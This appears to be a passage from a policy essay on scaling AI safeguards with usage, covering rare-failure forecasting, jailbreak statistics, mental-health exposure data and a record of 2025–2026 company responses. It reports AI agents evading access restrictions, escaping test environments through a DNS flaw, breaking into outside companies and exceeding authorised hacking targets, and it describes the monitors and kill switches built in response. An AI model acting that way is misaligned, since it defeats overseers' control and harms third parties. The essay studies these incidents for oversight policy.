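A provider cannot easily measure *p* if failures are too rare to show up in tests. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred. For the same reason, Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect that behavior absent during development will become prominent once a model is widely used.

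A test can miss a harmful answer even if it includes a prompt that can produce one, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 requests that a model should refuse. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. For the best-performing model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The researchers also found that harmless rewording could change a request's chance of getting a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

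These models are much weaker than the ones behind ChatGPT, so the percentages probably don't apply to ChatGPT. But testing has the same problem in both cases, because a model that refuses a request once may still comply on the five-thousandth attempt, and a very large service will receive that many.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the failures of a large deployment from a small test that had produced none. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

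They began by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the share of a model's answers to that query that show the unwanted behavior. If a query gets a bad answer once in 50,000 tries, its elicitation probability is 1 in 50,000, and a tester who tried it once would almost certainly record a pass. A tester who knows the probabilities can rank a thousand queries that all passed by how likely each is to fail.

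The worst query in a large set tends to be worse than the worst in a small one, much as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, predicts that such extremes often grow in a regular way. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, which is roughly the worst that *n* queries will contain. Jones and colleagues found that it approximately follows

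−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *c* and *k* are constants that depend on the model and the type of query. To estimate them, the researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, the highest scores fall close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

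This invented example uses two points instead of ten. The worst of 100 test queries gets a bad answer 1 time in 1,000,000 (10^−6), and the worst of 1,000 gets a bad answer 1 time in 100,000 (10^−5). The exponent shrinks by a sixth, from 6 to 5, and under the fitted law it shrinks by a sixth of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | Exponent | Chance of a bad answer from the worst query |
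|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 4.17 | About 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 3.47 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.89 | About 1 in 780 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would have at most a 1% chance of seeing a bad answer. But a set of a million queries is forecast to include one that fails about once in 780 tries, and somebody who found that query and repeated it a few thousand times would very probably get a bad answer. The typical query is no riskier than before, but a larger set contains more unusual ones.

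The researchers also used the same fitted line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, and the chance that at least one of *n* answers is bad. The second forecast uses 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, adapted to give each query its own *p*. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce a bad answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

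To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 forbidden subjects. For two Claude models and the base versions of both, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared this method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

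The forecasts of the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, against 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the rest must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error in plain probability was under two percentage points, since most of the probabilities were tiny. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time and the simpler one 72% of the time, which matters because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence.

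The other forecasts were more accurate. Their average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the share of queries above a chosen level, compared with more than 3 for the simpler method. For the chance of at least one bad answer, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific bad sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of conveying the same information. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled answers repeatedly and looked for any useful forbidden content. The worst-query forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average.

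They also tested behavior that no user had asked for. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions like those a deployer might write, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about actions like seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. The forecasts of the worst case were off by about 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. A developer whose model reaches many more deployers could use such a forecast to estimate how badly the model will behave under the worst set of instructions. However, answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to how a model acts in real work.

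The tests covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the sample. ChatGPT's daily traffic is more than a million times larger than a test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would have cost too much. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. Real attackers change their approach when a filter stops them, and ordinary users find new uses for a service.

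Schwarzer and Niekum tested the worst-query forecast on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, measuring how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the highest probability among 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast made from 250 others. This can happen when the small sample lacks a rare but dangerous kind of input, because curve fitting cannot supply the missing information.

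As a remedy, they propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the error about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They also warn that a model may learn to score well on the risk measure without becoming safer.

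Other researchers are finding ways to make these measurements with less computation. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and then correcting for the difference. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate the probability of a single rare event, which could supply more precise inputs for the forecast. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, concentrate their sampling on partial answers that seem to be heading toward a failure, so they don't need to train or build a second model.

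A provider could use the forecast to decide when to strengthen its safeguards. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and estimating how much longer a service can run at low risk. The provider would then act before the extra users arrived, whereas the EU's user threshold took effect for ChatGPT long after its user base had grown. So far the forecasts have been too inaccurate to prove that a service is safe, but they are useful as an early warning.

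### People in distress among ChatGPT's users

The best public figures on exposure at very large scale concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of each of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The table applies those shares to the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI reported in September 2026.

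| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People at 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

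The shares date from October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and may have changed since. The groups overlap, so adding their shares would count some users twice. OpenAI also warns that rare conditions are hard to measure. If its detection system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would produce a share of 0.1%, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania.

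These figures measure only exposure and do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any group of 1.2 billion people includes many who are thinking about suicide, and some of them may be better off for having talked to a chatbot. To find out whether the service leaves people worse off, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it. If the share stayed constant, the number of people with indicators of suicidal planning rose from 1.2 million to 1.8 million a week within a year, whether or not the model changed.

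The figures also don't measure how often ChatGPT responds badly to these people. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an October 2025 update to GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91%, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.8 million people would greatly overstate the harm.

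The same document contains some of the best evidence that a growing service can also become safer. OpenAI estimates that in real traffic the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% in conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health problems, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared responses to hard conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

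A 65% reduction leaves 35% of the failures, so it can offset use growing to about 2.9 times its earlier level (1 / 0.35). Weekly users grew by half in the following year. If the improvement lasted and the share of users in distress stayed the same, the total number of bad responses in these conversations fell by almost half. Expected harm therefore does not have to rise with use. But the improvement took work by OpenAI, which had more than 170 clinicians help define good responses, retrained the model and added checks. One such improvement would offset only about a year of growth at the rate seen between late 2024 and mid-2025, when ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in about nine months.

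### What long-running agents did

A change in what a model does can raise the risk for each user, even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step of a task. By the same formula that applies to users, the chance of at least one unwanted action is 0.2% over 20 steps and 18% over 2,000 steps. A person who gives the agent a week's work therefore runs a much larger risk than one who asks it a question.

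OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model able to work on its own for very long periods failed in ways that none of OpenAI's tests had covered. The failures appeared after OpenAI had tested the model and allowed staff limited use of it. In one case, the model spent about an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access so that it could publish its results, although its instructions limited it to an internal channel. Earlier models had given up when they met similar restrictions.

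The risk is greater than the step-by-step arithmetic suggests. The steps were not independent chances of an accident, because the model kept looking for a route until it found one. OpenAI also found that actions that each looked acceptable could together lead to a result nobody would have approved. Its existing safeguards mostly judged one action at a time, so they were less useful on longer tasks even where they worked as designed.

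OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, which the model had been worse at.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the several weeks before it published its account on July 20, 2026.

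OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failures, so its account is good evidence that a wider range of tasks can make existing tests and safeguards inadequate. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards are enough. OpenAI tested them on a small set of replays, and a day later it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face from a test environment.

Starting with a few users also kept the failures small and gave OpenAI time to respond. No test could have shown the company everything the model would do, but OpenAI could choose how many people would encounter its first unexpected behaviors.

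### Whether more capable models are safer

More capable models often follow rules better. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra triggered roughly half as many warnings of serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra also resisted jailbreaks better.

Safeguards have improved too. According to the British government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. But they could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, they can share it with thousands of others,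 so the extra hours protect the public mainly if the provider notices the new method and blocks it quickly.

There is also evidence that capability adds risk. In a British test of simulated cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorized targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The behavior became much less common when the testers stated more explicitly what was off limits, so a deployer could reduce this risk by writing clearer instructions. Separately, the AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

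Weaker monitoring can cancel out a lower failure rate. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but monitors catch 80% of its misbehavior instead of 90%. The share that monitors miss has doubled, so misbehavior goes uncaught just as often as before. If the new model can also do more damage each time, the risk has gone up. A provider that reports only how often its model misbehaves therefore leaves out how much of that misbehavior monitors catch and how much damage it can do.

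The evidence on both sides does not establish whether capability raises risk overall, because most of it comes from simulations and nobody has measured the harm that successive models do in the same real setting. It does give reason to doubt that better behavior always justifies weaker safeguards, or that greater capability makes a model more dangerous in every use.

### Matching the response to the growth

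When a service gains users who use it as earlier users did, the same failures happen more often, so the provider knows roughly what to expect. The most useful response is to lower the failure rate, starting with the most harmful failures. Human review and crisis support also have to grow with the number of cases, although Hand's formula would require only improvements worth their cost.

Heavier use by the same people calls for tests of long conversations, because a chatbot that behaves well for ten messages may not behave well for three hundred. Counting users would not reveal this difference. OpenAI has created such tests and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in them. It has also added reminders for users to take a break.

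Old failure rates are a poor guide if users bring new kinds of tasks or arrive from places where the provider has done little testing. Jones and colleagues' forecasts work best when future queries resemble past ones, so the provider should sample the new traffic, test it separately and write new rules before extrapolating. Before giving everyone new tools or longer-running agents, the provider can begin with a small group, watch whole tasks instead of single actions, and expand only after fixing the problems it finds.

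A provider should strengthen safeguards for a more capable model before releasing it, while no one is yet exposed to it. If the model is also harder to monitor, the provider has reason to rely more on measures that work without seeing its reasoning, such as restricting what it can access.

Some growth, such as that of ChatGPT's search feature in Europe in mid-2025, may be too fast for a provider to lower its failure rate quickly enough. The provider can still limit sign-ups or restrict the riskiest functions to a smaller group.

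## Do providers strengthen safeguards without being made to?

A law requiring providers to strengthen their safeguards would add little if they already did so reliably. Since early 2025, leading developers have delayed releases, paused training and paid for expensive monitoring without any known order from a regulator or court. They have also weakened some promises, and Google disclosed a serious failure only after a newspaper asked about it.

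The table lists eight cases by date. The last column shows what prompted each company to act, because a company that responds to its own test results can protect people sooner than one that waits for an incident.

| Company and date | What changed | What the company did | How long it took | What outsiders could go on | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons | Delayed the release for tests, then released it | Nearly a week | Press reports afterward | An internal warning |
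| Anthropic, February 2026 | Thresholds had proved hard to measure, and rivals might not make matching promises | Replaced some firm commitments with public goals | About two and a half years after its first policy | The published versions of the policy | Competition and measurement problems |
| Google, May 2026 | Gemini broke into three companies during a test | Disclosed the break-ins in September | Four months | A newspaper's reporting | A newspaper's inquiry |
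| OpenAI, July 2026 | Agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment | Paused some training, isolated research systems and extended monitoring | Two weeks for the main pause | METR's investigation | An incident |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra | Tightened security and paused work that fell short of it | Announced the next day | OpenAI's account, with a promise of outside tests | A test result, soon after an incident |
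| OpenAI, September 20, 2026 | A research model reached the internet during training | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's account | An incident |
| OpenAI, September 28, 2026 | Researchers raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra | Stopped its rollout | About seven weeks until GPT-6.2 Astra came out | OpenAI's account and press reports | Internal concerns |
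| Anthropic, November 2026 | The company was preparing to train its next model | Delayed the training, held back some general releases and adopted a 14-day wait | At least six weeks | Anthropic's account and its prospectus | No incident of its own, it says, but several across the industry |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. OpenAI's investigators found that training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the intrusion.

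OpenAI also had better safeguards available. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tests afterward and concluded that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But the agents in the original test ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's monitoring of its own research had focused on the uses it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which a model could use tools. The main failure was therefore that OpenAI had not extended its existing safeguards to its own research.

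After the break-in, OpenAI quickly stopped running frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing well, on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

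OpenAI also required stronger isolation for programs that models write and run. It designed the new network controls so that one breach would not be enough to reach the internet, and began developing automated attacks to test them. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". But work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so the pause did not directly interrupt the company's income.

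### What continuous monitoring costs

In the monitoring that OpenAI added, small detectors read the model's internal activity each time it produces a token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine what the model did, any reasoning it wrote down, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

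OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. A rival that skipped monitoring could therefore get about a fifth more work from the same machines. A company that fell behind would be constantly tempted to monitor less.

OpenAI's new monitoring system probably would have helped during the Hugging Face incident in July. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be.

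In a new incident on September 20, a research model in training exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, and got limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model used DNS requests to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

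The monitoring therefore worked in a case OpenAI had not planned for, but the isolation failed only a month after the company described its new network controls. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, then resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the live internet.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every request to run a model on research computers now needs the system's permission. If a job has lost its authorization, the system refuses its requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. Control Room is designed to refuse all requests if it breaks down. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case.

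CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for the system. OpenAI has not reported how often it uses Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops result from false alarms. The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system has decided to intervene.

### Astra and the limits of a written commitment

The Astra case is the strongest evidence that a company's own policy can make it act before anyone is hurt. When OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability, it slowed development until it had suitable safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including outside training and evaluation, and paused internal work that did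 not meet the new security standard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI said that Astra had not taken part in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the test result came only 17 days after the company disclosed that intrusion, when governments and journalists were watching OpenAI closely. It is hard to know whether the same result would have led to the same response in the spring.

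GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI released with a Critical rating, and the company added stricter internal isolation and stronger protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI limited the model's most powerful hacking functions to selected users, and acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that development needs protection as well as release, partly because a capable model could take harmful actions without any malicious user.

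On September 28, OpenAI stopped the rollout of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorized behavior. This is a better example of restraint than the August case in one respect, because OpenAI gave up a release it had already planned. However, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

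By then, OpenAI had turned some of these decisions into a regular procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The dangers differ at each stage. In research, the main protection is isolation. Once staff are using a model, they may give it access to the company's code, messages and internal systems, so protection depends more on the model's behavior and on monitoring.

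The reviews rely on safety cases, which OpenAI expects to slow its releases, but the standard for these cases is still being developed. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An approved safety case at OpenAI therefore does not yet provide the same assurance as one for a nuclear reactor.

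The framework that worked in August is also changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds, most of which date from 2023. The new version may well be stricter, since OpenAI plans to include the safeguards it added over the summer. But the company will decide what its top threshold requires just when meeting those requirements has become expensive.

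### Anthropic's weaker promises and longer delays

In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without an incident to prompt it. Members of its safety team had warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that rivals were hurrying to release their own models and that Amodei was closing an investment round valuing the company at more than $61 billion, but he ordered tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

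Amodei called the decision painful, but the company gave up little. The case shows that a company will accept a short delay to answer a specific question about danger. It is weaker evidence of what the company would have done if the answer had been bad and the necessary protections had taken six months of work.

Anthropic has since loosened its written rules, narrowing its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025 and replacing some firm commitments with public goals in February 2026. But that same month, it also began a much longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

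So the company was promising less and, at least with Mythos, holding back for longer. This supports Anthropic's argument that rigid promises are a poor measure of how carefully it behaves. But customers and governments could not have predicted the delay from the new policy or insisted on it.

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

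Anthropic is using a six-week delay in training its next model to strengthen its defenses. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of people from building models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in all. It had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computers to make its most sensitive model weights harder to steal. It was also replacing some outside software with its own.

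Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. The hold is narrower than headlines about a pause suggest, because the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic will wait two weeks after training a new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security work as soon as it has approved the model for internal use.

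### How much time the delay buys

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the pretraining delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although they think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

The gap between six weeks and three days exists mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with existing models and use what they find when pretraining starts in January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. In the notes to his essay, he acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will offset some of the delay, but by no means all.

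The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps it for several generations of models. Lifland estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

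These figures come from an uncertain forecast of how AI research will speed up, and they measure only how much later dangerous abilities arrive. They are good evidence against calling the six weeks a significant slowdown of AI progress, but weaker evidence against the delay as a safety measure, because weights that are harder to steal are worth having even if the next model arrives on nearly the same date.

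But the time may be less useful than it used to be. METR used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. If that pace continues, safeguards will have about six months to catch up with an improvement that used to take a year.

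### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company's own statements are the only source for the plan and the delay, and the company decides when its protections are good enough to go ahead.

There is some outside evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's share prospectus in October disclosed a choice to postpone pretraining "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. Securities law gives outsiders more assurance here than any AI safety law does.

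The 14-day wait is harder to check. Anthropic's rule forbids research that makes models more capable but allows research on safety, and some work could reasonably count as either. Training a model to follow long instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both easier to control and more useful. Amodei's essay suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches points out that the essay promises neither a check on the 14 days nor a published log of how staff use the new model.

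The main remedy so far is embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, calling them the key to verifying any promise about pace, and he also wants the law to require them. Six METR staff now have employee-like access at Anthropic. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

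Mowshowitz welcomes the commitments but thinks neither company has given evaluators as much access as an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Redaction can also be a serious limit. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November report on the speed of the company's research.

METR has nevertheless used its access to reach conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. On October 20 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from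 the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reasoning matters for a duty to scale safeguards. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the risk will rise as those limits disappear unless safeguards improve enough to compensate. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the higher risk.

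### Other companies' test failures

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about their failures than the law requires, so they may look worse than companies that publish less. After OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face on July 21, 2026, Anthropic voluntarily searched 141,000 of its own test runs, and on July 30 it reported that Claude had broken into three organizations. Without that search, the public might never have learned of the break-ins.

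Google took longer to disclose similar events. Its Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during a test of hacking ability. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the other two it found credentials in a public collection of code. KTVU reports that Google disclosed the attacks on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published accounts of comparable incidents, so Google could have come forward without being the first.

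Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse model had broken into another company. It attributed the failure to a mistaken setting that let the model reach the internet during a test by the security startup Irregular. This may fully explain how the model got out, but it does not explain why the model then attacked somebody else's systems.

These four companies had similar failures within a few months. A fixed deadline for reporting incidents would have made little difference to OpenAI but a great deal to Google. A legal minimum mostly changes the behavior of companies that publish less, so looking only at those that already publish a lot can lead us to underestimate its effect.

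### Two readings of the record

Supporters of voluntary action can point out that OpenAI acted on a test result in August and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, in each case before the model was known to have harmed anyone. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of a warning. No statute would have produced a two-week pause within days of the July incident, and a regulator probably would not have known what to ask for.

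Amodei also calls his theory of why good practices spread a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in may praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, giving rivals a false impression of what attracts staff.

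Embedded evaluators are a plausible example of this theory, since OpenAI followed Anthropic within about two months. But by the end of November the White House had also endorsed similar steps in an accord that Anthropic and other leading companies signed, so competition for staff is probably not the only explanation.

The delay also did not scare investors away. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it was announced. Part of that rise came from MSCI adding the company to its global stock indexes the same day, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy the shares. The rise is still some evidence that shareholders will not always punish a company for moving carefully, though they might have reacted differently if the delay had cost the company a product.

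The less favorable reading is that companies act mainly after incidents, and only for as long as they choose. OpenAI made its broadest changes after July's break-in, although it had seen warning signs earlier and already had protections that would have worked. Anthropic attributes its November delay to a higher standard of safety rather than an incident, but in September Amodei cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

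Companies can also reverse these steps. OpenAI could reduce its monitoring if the 20% overhead became too great. California's Senate Bill 53 requires the company to publish material changes to its safety framework, but a cut in the share of research it monitors might not count as one. Companies can change their political positions quickly too. According to Tech Trenches, a draft federal bill that Anthropic was promoting in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Six weeks later, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed.

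The competitive pressure on these companies is unlikely to ease by itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make a coordinated slowdown possible. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

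Both readings fit part of the evidence, but the second is more useful for deciding whether a legal duty is needed. The favorable cases show that companies can strengthen safeguards quickly when their managers are convinced of a danger, but not that managers will be convinced in time or stay convinced when a rival is ahead. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

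The record also includes no case that began because a service had gained users, a gap that matters for services with a billion users. All eight cases concern what a model could do, what it did in a test, or how the company wrote its rules. OpenAI's improvements to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress come closest, and they show that a company can make a popular service safer while it grows. But OpenAI has published no user count at which it must make further improvements, whereas its Preparedness Framework at least specified what a Critical result required.

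## Do the rules for pipelines, dams and banks carry over to AI?

American rules set the number of nearby buildings at which a pipeline operator must act. Supporters of the infrastructure view want lawmakers to set similar thresholds for AI providers. Some differences between an AI service and a pipe or dam strengthen the case for such a duty, but others mean lawmakers cannot simply copy the older rules.

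### Faster growth that the company seeks

Equalizer Dam stood for more than ninety years before the apartments came, but ChatGPT's weekly users doubled in about nine months between late 2024 and mid-2025. If a service doubles every *T* months, then over a deadline of *d* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*)

Pipeline operators get 24 months to respond when the population near a pipeline grows. A service growing at ChatGPT's pace would expand more than sixfold in that time. A three-month deadline would limit that growth to about 26%. Fast growth strengthens the case for a continuing duty, because a service soon becomes much larger than it was when the provider tested it at release. But it also makes the older laws' deadlines far too long for AI.

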